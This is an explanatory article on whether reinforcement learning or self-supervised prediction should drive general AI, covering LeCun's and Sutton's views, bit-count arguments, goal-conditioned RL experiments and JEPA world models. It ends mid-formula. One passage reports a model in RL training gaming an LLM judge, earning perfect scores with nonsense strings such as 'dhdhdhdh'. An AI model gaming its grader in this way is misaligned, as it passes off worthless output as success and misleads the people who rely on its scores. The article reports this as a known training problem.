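# Reinforcement Learning or Unsupervised Learning as the Route to General Intelligence: The Debate Among Machine-Learning Researchers

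## What are the two kinds of learning, and what is in dispute?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program adjusts itself to data, so engineers do not have to write out its behaviour rule by rule. Reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning are two of its main forms. In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to gain more of them. In unsupervised learning, it learns from data without correct answers attached, today mostly by predicting one part of the data from another. Researchers who hope to build a machine with the breadth of human intelligence use both, but they disagree about which should account for most of what the machine learns.

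Two people are closely associated with the two answers. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping develop deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. As he told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has long advocated learning by prediction, and he now chairs a company, AMI Labs, while working on systems that learn this way.

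Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, developed much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, wrote its best-known textbook with Andrew Barto, and received the 2024 Turing Award. He regards learning from reward as the basis of intelligence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he has co-founded Oak Lab to build machines that keep learning from their own experience.

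### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot with a camera and an arm faces a cup on a table. Someone could show the robot thousands of photographs, each labeled "cup" or "no cup". The robot guesses the label, compares its guess with the correct one and adjusts. This is supervised learning, which means learning from examples paired with the correct answer. It is limited by the supply of labels, and LeCun and Ishan Misra observed in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that nobody can label everything in the world. Sutton objected in KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the teaching signal exists only during a special training phase, and that a game-playing program that learns from an expert's moves can get no better than the expert.

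Learning is unsupervised when the robot has the photographs without the marks. It might group them by resemblance, putting the cups together although nobody has named them. The main modern form is self-supervised learning, in which the machine hides part of its input and learns to predict it from the rest. For example, the robot watches a video of a hand pushing the cup towards the edge of the table and predicts the next frame. It can then compare its prediction with the actual frame, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. LeCun and Misra's definition also covers predicting earlier frames from later ones, or missing words from the rest of a sentence.

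In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot moves its arm and receives a reward of 1 if it lifts the cup and 0 otherwise. A reward is a single number that measures how well the learner is doing. It doesn't show why an attempt failed, so a robot that drops the cup must try again to find out whether it gripped too low or too loosely. The robot's data also depend on its actions, so it won't learn what a handle is good for if it never touches one.

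A person could also guide the robot's arm through the lift while the robot records the motor commands. The robot could then learn to issue the same commands in the same situation. This is imitation learning, a form of supervised learning in which the correct answers are actions.

### Prediction as a formula

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model so as to lower this quantity, the next-token prediction loss:

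$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm makes the penalty larger as this probability falls. In the text "the robot lifted the cup", a probability of 0.9 for "cup" adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

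The same scheme works for other kinds of data. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe it as a rule that splits each sample into an input and a target, and a network that learns to map the input to the target. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, but they concede that people usually choose the rule and the data, often with considerable expertise.

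### Reward as a formula

An RL problem runs in steps. At step $t$ the robot finds itself in a state $s_t$ (the positions of arm and cup), takes an action $a_t$ (a turn of the joints) and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it chooses an action in a given situation; the formula gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The robot tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, or return:

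$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kevin Murphy (2024) calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker lift is worth slightly more. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, and reaching for the cup would have no value because its reward comes later.

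A value function $V(s)$ is a learned estimate of the average return, or total future reward, from state $s$ under the current policy. Value differs from reward because a state can have a high value before any reward has arrived, such as when the hand has closed firmly round the cup.

How does the robot improve? One family of methods adjusts the policy directly, by what researchers call a policy-gradient update:

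$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \big(G_t - V(s_t)\big) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The last term, beginning with $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The value in the bracket scales the change, and its sign determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts from some position, so that $V$ is 0.6 if we ignore the discount. A success gives $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, which makes the actions that led to it more likely, while a failure gives $-0.6$, which makes them less likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses $G_t$ alone. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that subtracting the expected value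 reduces the noise in the update without biasing it.

This update has to wait for the outcome. Temporal-difference learning, Sutton's best-known contribution, lets the robot learn along the way from changes in its own expectations. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It compares the estimate before a step, $V(s_t)$, with a better-informed one after it, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. Say the robot's estimate is 0.3 as the hand approaches and 0.7 once the fingers have closed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward yet, the error is $0.99 \times 0.7 - 0.3$, or about 0.39. The robot raises its estimate for the earlier state by a fraction of that amount. It can also put $\delta_t$ in place of the bracket in the policy update, so that closing the fingers becomes more likely before the robot has lifted any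 cup. Sutton's example comes from chess, where capturing a piece raises the player's expectation of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture. He told KDnuggets that, in neuroscientists' now-standard theory of the brain's reward system, the chemical dopamine carries this same error.

### Knowing what will happen next

Model-free RL learns behaviour directly, such as which motion brings reward in a given position, and doesn't require the robot to predict what the cup will do. Model-based RL also learns or uses a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, usually given an action. LeCun describes it to Manyika as a function from the present state and an imagined action to the next state. Sutton calls the same thing a transition model. The robot can use this model to plan, which means choosing actions by searching through their predicted consequences.

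Dupoux and colleagues distinguish model-free learners from planners by when they compute what to do. A model-free learner does this during training and stores the result as quick reactions, while a planner does it when it acts. If someone fills the cup to the brim, a model-free robot may need many spills to learn a gentler lift, while one whose world model covers liquids can simulate the motion first.

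The world model also makes the two kinds of learning harder to separate. The robot improves the model by predicting what will happen and comparing the prediction with what did happen, which is self-supervised learning by the definition above. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that this transition model is "not learned from reward". A complete reinforcement learner, as he conceives it, therefore includes a predictive learner.

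### How language models use both

Builders of language models start with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text by lowering the loss given earlier. They can then treat the same network as a policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the state as the user's request plus whatever the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the probability the model gives to each candidate token. Since the model picks its tokens partly at random, policy-gradient methods suit it well, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also points out.

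The reward can come from people or from an automatic check. In RL from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more probable. Engineers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict these ratings, because no one could read every answer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running the code the model has written. The value function $V$ is optional here. One method, ReMax, replaces it with the score of a single answer that the model produces by always taking its most probable token.

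Pretraining and RL update the model with nearly the same calculation. A pretraining step raises the log-probability of a token that a person wrote. An RL step raises or lowers the log-probability of a token that the model generated, by an amount that depends on the reward.

### One procedure under two names

LeCun counts pretraining as self-supervised learning, and Murphy's textbook uses the training of a language model as its example of the term. Synced (2019) reported that LeCun had replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in a well-known comparison of the kinds of learning. In TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020), he said he changed the term because the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning". He and Misra also called "unsupervised" misleading, because a system that predicts its input receives more feedback than one that learns from labels or rewards.

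Sutton regards the same procedure as mimicry. He told Patel that language models learn from examples of what a person did in a situation, with the implied advice to do the same. This is supervised learning as he described it to KDnuggets, with a teaching signal that disappears once training ends. Patel objected that predicting the next token is surely a prediction about what comes next. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, "not what the world will give them in response".

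Both descriptions are accurate, because in text the observations and the actions are both words. For the robot they are different kinds of data. Predicting the next frame of a video in which somebody lifts a cup is self-supervised learning about the world, while predicting the commands that a demonstrator sent to the arm is imitation. A sentence on a web page is both an event that can be predicted and a human action that can be copied. During pretraining the model learns to predict such sentences, and in use it writes new ones by sampling from its predictions.

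The choice of name affects how people judge the debate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-signed, credits self-supervised learning with the rise of the GPT models. Sutton's description would credit the same success to imitation. LeCun does not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence, so their achievements support learning by prediction in general but not the particular system he wants to build.

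Sutton made the terms even more confusing in 2017, when he told KDnuggets that "prediction learning", learning from what actually happens next, was "the unsupervised supervised learning". The learner gets a correct answer to learn from, but no teacher has to supply it. LeCun prefers the term "self-supervised" for almost the same reason.

### What each man means by intelligence

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to build. Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from *Basic Questions*, in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". On this view, a system without a goal has no intelligence. When Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, to predict the next token, Sutton replied that accurate prediction changes nothing in the world and so does not count as a goal.

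LeCun rejects the phrase "general intelligence" because he thinks evolution specialised human intelligence for the tasks that mattered for survival. As he points out to Manyika, a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. He has used "advanced machine intelligence" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging a system by how fast it acquires new skills, including useful ones that no human has. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun says intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

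Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that no finite system does everything well, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and that people think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. This exchange has little bearing on how machines should learn. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, which is what most researchers mean by "general intelligence", the phrase he dislikes.

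If intelligence is the achievement of goals, learning from reward looks fundamental and prediction looks like a means. If intelligence is the ability to foresee consequences, prediction looks fundamental and a planner can take the goal as given. Neither definition can therefore settle which kind of learning is fundamental, because each already favours its holder's answer.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

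**Which signal supplies most of a machine's knowledge?** By the time the robot can handle cups, it has learned about weight, balance, handles and spilling. LeCun says nearly all of this knowledge should come from prediction rather than reward. Sutton is less opposed to this than his reputation suggests. He told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as "a small, crucial part". He objects to training machines to predict human writing.

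**Which should come first?** The robot could watch videos for a year before it moves its arm, or it could start moving on the first day. Language models follow the first pattern. Patel defended it because pretraining lets a model make reasonable attempts, some of which succeed and can be rewarded. Sutton disagreed. He said that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a system without a goal has no standard for judging one thing to say as better than another. Infants don't clearly support either order. Dupoux and colleagues describe how babies tune their hearing to their native language by listening, before they can do much else, and later learn to walk by trial and error, with little help from watching adults.

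**Is either enough alone?** LeCun has argued in print that neither is. He, Dupoux and Malik write that it is hard to tell causes from mere correlations by observation, and that learning from action takes very large numbers of attempts even for simple tasks. Sutton's agent also combines reward with a predictive model. If a machine that uses both signals succeeds, that is evidence on this question only. To learn how much each signal contributed, or whether the order mattered, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

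## How much can a machine learn from a reward, compared with a prediction?

LeCun begins his case for prediction by counting the bits of information a machine gets from each kind of learning. At the 2016 NIPS conference, the main annual meeting in machine learning, he said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), the analogy became one of the field's most popular memes.

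In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from about the same time, LeCun estimated how many bits of information each of the three layers supplies. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reinforcement learner predicts a reward that arrives once in a while, which supplies "a few bits for some samples". A supervised learner predicts a category or a few numbers, which supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Picking one label out of about 1,000 takes ten bits, the low end of that range. A machine that predicts any part of its input, such as the next frames of a video, gets millions of bits per sample. When the robot from the first section drops its cup, the reward is a single 0, while the video of the fall contains millions of pixel values.

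LeCun concluded from this that the more we ask a machine to predict, the larger it can be, because a large network needs a great deal of information to set its parameters. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and had made the same point about the brain. A brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its cells, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds. That leaves about $10^5$ synapses to set every second, and Hinton argued that only the senses deliver enough information to do so. The argument assumes that experience has to set each synapse separately. If genes fix much of the wiring, or if a brain works well with many synapses only loosely set, the brain needs less information from experience.

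LeCun warned about his own count: "But these are unreliable bits!" A video frame can be followed by many possible next frames, and a network trained to minimise its error on all of them predicts their average, which is a blur. LeCun revised his cake analogy in 2019, renaming its largest layer "self-supervised". According to Synced, he conceded then that the method did not yet work well on video.

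More recently, LeCun (2026) applied similar arithmetic to children in *World Models*. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 1 byte a second, for a total of $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A language model trains on about $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens of 3 bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. So the child has taken in slightly more data than the model. But both figures count data for prediction, so the comparison bears on whether machines should learn from video or from text, and hardly at all on reward. It also counts raw bytes, and much of the visual data is repetitive because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next.

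### The information in a pass or a fail

Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it was beforehand. At $p = 0.5$ it is exactly 1 bit. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.47, and at $p = 0.01$ about 0.08. A success at odds of one in a hundred is informative when it happens (6.6 bits), but 99 attempts in 100 end in the failure that anyone would have expected, and each of those is worth about 0.014 bits. The length of the attempt appears nowhere in the formula. The model may write ten tokens or a million and the limit stays the same.

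Suppose the same model instead learns to predict a text of 10,000 tokens. Each token carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. This is the prediction loss from the first section in different units. A token given a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, and at that average the text supplies 30,000 bits. An attempt of the same length supplies at most 1 bit. If only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the text supplies about 370,000 times as much as an attempt does.

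### Estimates for language models

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated the gap for actual systems in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens with no idea which comes next gains about 16 bits from seeing the right one. For most of pretraining the model can already guess well, so Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits. As a check, he assumed GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens, which would give it room to store about 3 bits per token.

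For RL, Ord assumed attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, based on the published lengths of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, he guessed at a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimated that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Companies rarely publish the lengths of their training attempts, so the upper end of that range is based on a guess. Ord also stressed that these figures are upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in a text, and a reward that gives credit for partial success can carry more than 1 bit.

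Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that RL also gives an untrained model fewer *bits per sample* than pretraining does. Suppose the model has to complete "The sky is". In pretraining it learns that the next word is "blue", which is worth 16.6 bits if it has 100,000 words to choose from. In RL it guesses "halcyon" and learns that this was wrong, which by the formula above is worth about 0.0002 bits on average. Patel argued that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. If so, an untrained model spends nearly all its training at success rates so low that rewards provide almost no information. He used the same reasoning to explain why programs that learn games do well by playing against themselves. An equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a result carries the most information.

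Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a separate problem with how training uses this one bit. He told Patel in October 2025 that RL amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model might make a hundred attempts at a problem and get three right. Training then makes every token in those three more probable, including the mistakes the model made before it reached the answer. Karpathy called RL terrible, but he thought the imitation learning that came before it was much worse.

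Some researchers dispute how general the limit is, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects several of their replies. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. The first reward does carry more information, 20 bits compared with about 3, but the model would need a million attempts on average to receive it. Susan Zhang pointed out that the limit comes from giving one pass-or-fail reward for a whole attempt, and that rewards for intermediate steps would supply more information as attempts grew longer.

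Karpathy explained to Patel why such rewards are hard to provide. A final answer is easy to check, but no simple test can grade a partly finished proof. Developers therefore use another language model as a judge, and the model in training learns to produce outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly. In one case the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and that the judge happened to rate as correct.

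### A test of the argument

If rewards carry so little information, a model should need very few parameters to store what it learns from them. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's own parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. At its smallest setting, LoRA adds 3 million parameters to a model of 8 billion. The researchers trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. The added parameters should have had ample room for that, and training them worked as well as training the whole model. But in supervised learning, small sets of added parameters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

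In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained a Qwen model on school-level word problems, adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. RL raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95 per cent and supervised training 84. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

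These results support the count but weaken the conclusion people draw from it. The rewards carried little information, as the theory requires. Yet 26 bytes, or 208 bits, were enough for a large improvement, and the method that received far more bits per example did worse when limited to the same 26 bytes.

### Why some bits are worth more than others

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the bits describe. A worked solution mixes the steps that matter with its author's phrasing and layout, and because nothing marks which is which, the model has to learn all of it. In RL, the model writes several solutions itself, and the reward separates the ones that worked from the ones that did not. Over many attempts, the features that go with success add up, while the accidental ones cancel out.

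Pretraining has the same problem on a larger scale. Patel's example is a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". No model, however intelligent, could work out the next word, but training still adjusts the model's parameters towards whatever the writer put. In the video of the falling cup, most of the bits describe the grain of the table and the shadows on the wall, whereas the robot's reward of 0 concerns only its own grip.

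LeCun accepts much of this. He designed JEPA, his alternative to models that predict raw data, to predict only an abstract summary of what comes next, so that it can ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details. It therefore doesn't have to predict most of the millions of bits he counted in 2016. His case for prediction then depends on how much useful knowledge remains in the summary, which can't be measured by counting pixels.

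The same reasoning implies a limit on what rewards can teach. Nobody could write out how to solve word problems in 208 bits, so the Qwen model must have had nearly all the necessary knowledge already. Morris and colleagues note that it may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed larger updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that labels itself speculative, argues that RL can make small, precise changes to a model, sometimes with strong gains in as few as ten training steps, but provides too few bits to teach a language from nothing. The essay adds that training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts works less well than RL, although the data are the same and every token supplies a signal. If that holds generally, RL's advantage must come from its training objective.

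Ord has a different guess about the effect of the missing bits. He suspects that RL produces great skill in the areas it covers and little improvement elsewhere, whereas pretraining covers every topic that people have written about. His evidence came from DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. When Patel raised this with Sutton, Sutton replied that the designers had never aimed for one agent that could play all the games. He also said that no current method, including the deep learning behind language models, transfers knowledge well from one situation to another.

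### Learning from more than the reward

Sutton's main objection to the count is that it leaves out most of what an agent learns from. Patel had asked him how many bits a second a person picks up in a new job, and whether temporal-difference learning could learn that fast. Sutton wasn't sure whether it could, but he rejected the premise that all learning has to come from reward. "We don't just learn from the reward," he said. "We learn from all the data." In his agent, the transition model does this.

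In *bits per sample*, Patel gives the example of someone who runs a company for ten years and finds out at the end whether it succeeded, which is one bit of information. She has also learned how customers behave, whom to hire and what things cost, and almost none of this came from the final outcome.

So the bits argument is strong against a machine that learns only from reward and has no model of its world, but weak against the agent Sutton proposes, which has the same millions of bits available as LeCun's. LeCun had made nearly the same distinction in his early slides, where he wrote that the cake was "not a jab at RL" and that model-free RL works in games but not really in the real world. He also included a diagram of Dyna, a 1991 design by Sutton in which an agent tries out actions in a learned model before it takes them.

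The remaining problem is one of engineering. An agent gets a lot of information from its sensations but rarely gets a reward, so researchers have looked for ways to turn those sensations into a signal that improves its behaviour.

### Hindsight replay and auxiliary tasks

Supporters of RL responded with their own version of the cake. Researchers at DeepMind drew it covered with cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017. He explained that the extra cherries would come from hindsight experience replay, which Synced summarises as assuming that whatever happened was the goal.

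Suppose the robot has to push the cup to the left edge of the table but pushes it to the middle, so the reward is 0. The robot has still shown how to push a cup to the middle, so the program stores the attempt a second time with "the middle" as its goal and a reward of 1. It can do the same for other places the cup passed through. For this to work, the policy must take the goal $g$ as an input, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and the program must be able to tell from the robot's observations whether a goal has been reached. The additional information comes from these observations, and the original reward still carries less than a bit.

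In 2016, DeepMind's UNREAL agent learned to play games while the same network also practised auxiliary tasks, such as predicting whether a reward was about to arrive and finding actions that changed parts of the screen. The network could learn from these tasks even when the agent scored no points, and the features it learned from them could also help the agent choose its actions in the game.

### Self-supervised reinforcement learning

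Some recent systems learn to reach goals from self-supervised signals alone. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) agreed with LeCun that rare rewards supply too little information to train a large network. They noted that RL researchers typically used networks of 2 to 5 layers, while other fields used hundreds. They asked whether a reinforcement learner could use a much deeper network if its signal came from prediction.

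Their method, contrastive RL, has a network called the critic that learns to recognise which states follow from which actions. The critic receives a state and an action, along with a set of candidate future states. One candidate did occur later in the same attempt, while the others come from different attempts. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f(s_i, a_i, g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i, a_i, g_j)}}$$

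Here $f$ is the critic's score for how well a future state fits a state and action, $g_i$ is the future state that actually followed, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. The fraction is the probability the critic assigns to the correct candidate, so this is the same kind of loss that trains a language model to predict the next token. Picking one of 512 candidates, the batch size in these experiments, can supply up to 9 bits, and a single attempt of 1,000 steps contains many such examples. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the agent's goal. The critic thus serves as a value function, although it learned by prediction, without rewards or demonstrations.

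The researchers tested this on simulated robots: an arm that moves objects, a four-legged "ant" in mazes, and a humanoid. They counted how many of 1,000 time steps the robot, or the object it had to move, spent near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing a cube (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
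| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 | 25 times |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 50 times |

Behaviour changed along with the scores. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in the maze. Performance in that maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, the depth in the paper's title, though only the critic was that deep. The policy stayed at 512 layers because its training became unstable when it was deeper. Training with the 1,024-layer critic took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

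Wang and colleagues also gave deeper networks to three standard temporal-difference methods, two of which used hindsight replay. Adding layers beyond the fourth either didn't help these methods or made them worse. This fits LeCun's claim that a richer prediction task can support a larger machine. But the richness of the task isn't the whole explanation, because two self-supervised methods based on imitation also mostly failed to benefit from depth. How the methods learn values may matter too. Temporal-difference methods usually estimate a number, while contrastive RL chooses among candidates, and earlier researchers had improved temporal-difference methods by having them choose among categories instead.

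The other comparison favours Sutton's emphasis on action, because a rich signal was of little use without an agent that found informative data. The researchers let one network collect all the experience and had a deep and a shallow network learn from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network collected the data, but both did about equally badly when a shallow network collected it and explored poorly. The method also brought little benefit on fixed datasets collected in advance, and in two of three such tests greater depth sharply reduced performance.

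All of this took place in simulation, and the networks received the robots' positions and speeds as 17 to 268 numbers instead of camera images. The networks were also small compared with language models. One with 32 layers had about 2 million parameters.

Two 2026 papers suggest that depth was partly making up for other weaknesses. *ANCRe* describes a way for a network to learn its own shortcuts between layers. With this method, 16 layers matched or beat 64 on this kind of task. *Three Steps at a Time* reports that using three-action sequences instead of single actions let a 2-layer network match a 16-layer one in the hardest ant maze.

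Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the critic predicts. Theirs estimates how long the agent will take to reach the goal, using statistics that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive. If $T$ is the number of steps until arrival, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T > t)$$

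so every step at which the agent has probably not yet arrived lowers the value. An attempt that never reaches the goal is still informative, because it shows that $T$ is longer than the attempt.

In the first version, the humanoid reached its target every time but lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival, because the critic's output depended only on the time of first contact. The researchers then defined arrival as staying at the goal for up to 32 steps in a row, and the humanoid learned to slow down. With 32 layers, the method clearly beat 64-layer contrastive RL on 7 of 12 tasks. In a maze four times the usual size it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for contrastive RL.

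It did worse than contrastive RL on only one task, a hard version of pushing a cube with an arm. The arm explores by varying its movements at random and rarely touches the cube. The program relabels each attempt's outcome as its goal, so the goal is usually to leave the cube where it was, which the arm can achieve by doing nothing.

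## What does LeCun propose in place of reinforcement learning?

LeCun wants a machine to work out what to do by searching when it has to act, instead of learning from rewards which actions to take. In the *World Models* lecture, one of his recommendations to other researchers was to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favour of model-predictive control. He would still use RL, but "only when planning doesn't yield the predicted outcome", and then "to adjust the world model or the critic".

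Model-predictive control is much older than deep learning. An engineer writes equations for how a machine responds to its controls. A computer uses them to search for the series of control settings with the best predicted result, and the machine carries out the start of that series. The computer then measures what happened and searches again. LeCun traces this kind of planning to a procedure from 1962. But nobody has such equations for a cluttered kitchen, so he wants the machine to learn its predictive model from video and records of actions.

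### From a camera image to a plan

Suppose the robot from the first section has to put its cup on a shelf. Its encoder, a neural network, turns the camera image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, the representation. A second network, the predictor, takes this representation and a possible action $a_t$ and forecasts the next representation:

$$z_t = \mathrm{Enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

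The hat marks a prediction. The robot can feed $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into the predictor with another action to predict several steps ahead without moving.

To set the task, somebody gives the robot a photograph $o_g$ of the cup on the shelf, which the encoder turns into $z_g$. A planner then looks for the actions whose imagined result lies closest to the goal:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \left\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \right\|^2$$

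Here $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of actions the planner looks ahead, and the distance on the right is the cost. The formula contains no reward, and setting a new task requires only a new photograph.

The search is simple. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that LeCun helped design. Its planner draws 300 random action sequences and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, draws 300 new sequences resembling those, and repeats. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the planner runs up to 30 rounds, comparing as many as 9,000 sequences before the agent acts. The agent then carries out the plan, looks at the new image and plans again.

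LeCun's full design also includes guardrail cost functions, which penalise plans that break safety constraints, whatever the task. He also wants the system to plan at several levels. In his example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris, the top level plans large steps, such as getting to the airport. The distance to the airport then becomes the cost function for the level below, which plans how to reach the street and find a taxi. Higher levels work with less detail, so they can predict further ahead.

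### What remains of reinforcement learning

Planning only a few steps ahead doesn't show whether the resulting position will turn out well in the long run. The critic in LeCun's advice is a learned estimate of future cost, which is the value function from the first section with its sign reversed.

Suppose the robot predicted that its plan would leave a cup standing on the shelf, but the cup tipped over. The robot can compare the predicted representation with the one its encoder computes from the new image, and train the predictor on the difference. This is self-supervised learning by the definitions in the first section, but LeCun lists it under RL, presumably because the data come from the robot's own attempt. Using the costs that followed to correct the critic is RL in the ordinary sense.

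LeCun's machine would have a value function and would learn from its mistakes. He objects to model-free RL as the main way of acquiring behaviour, because a policy learned that way cannot predict what an action will do.

### Why the model predicts representations

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are finitely many. Nobody can do the same for every possible video frame, a problem LeCun told Manyika is "mathematically intractable". Some researchers cut frames into small squares and treat these like words. LeCun thinks this doesn't work very well either, because most of the detail in the next frame can't be predicted from earlier frames.

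He compares his alternative to the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity. It works because it ignores the position and speed of every molecule. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is supposed to find such a description by itself, by training the encoder and the predictor together to lower the prediction error between representations:

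$$L_{\text{pred}} = \left\| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

The encoder computes the target $z_{t+1}$ from the next frame. This loss has a useless solution, called collapse. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, say all zeros, the predictor can also output zeros and the error is exactly 0. A collapsed model can't plan, because the starting point, the goal and every imagined outcome have the same representation, so every plan appears to reach the goal. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, since its targets are the frames themselves.

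### Preventing collapse

One remedy is distillation, which uses two copies of the encoder. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hide patches of a video and train the model to lower

$$\left\| P\big(\Delta, E_\theta(x)\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\|_1$$

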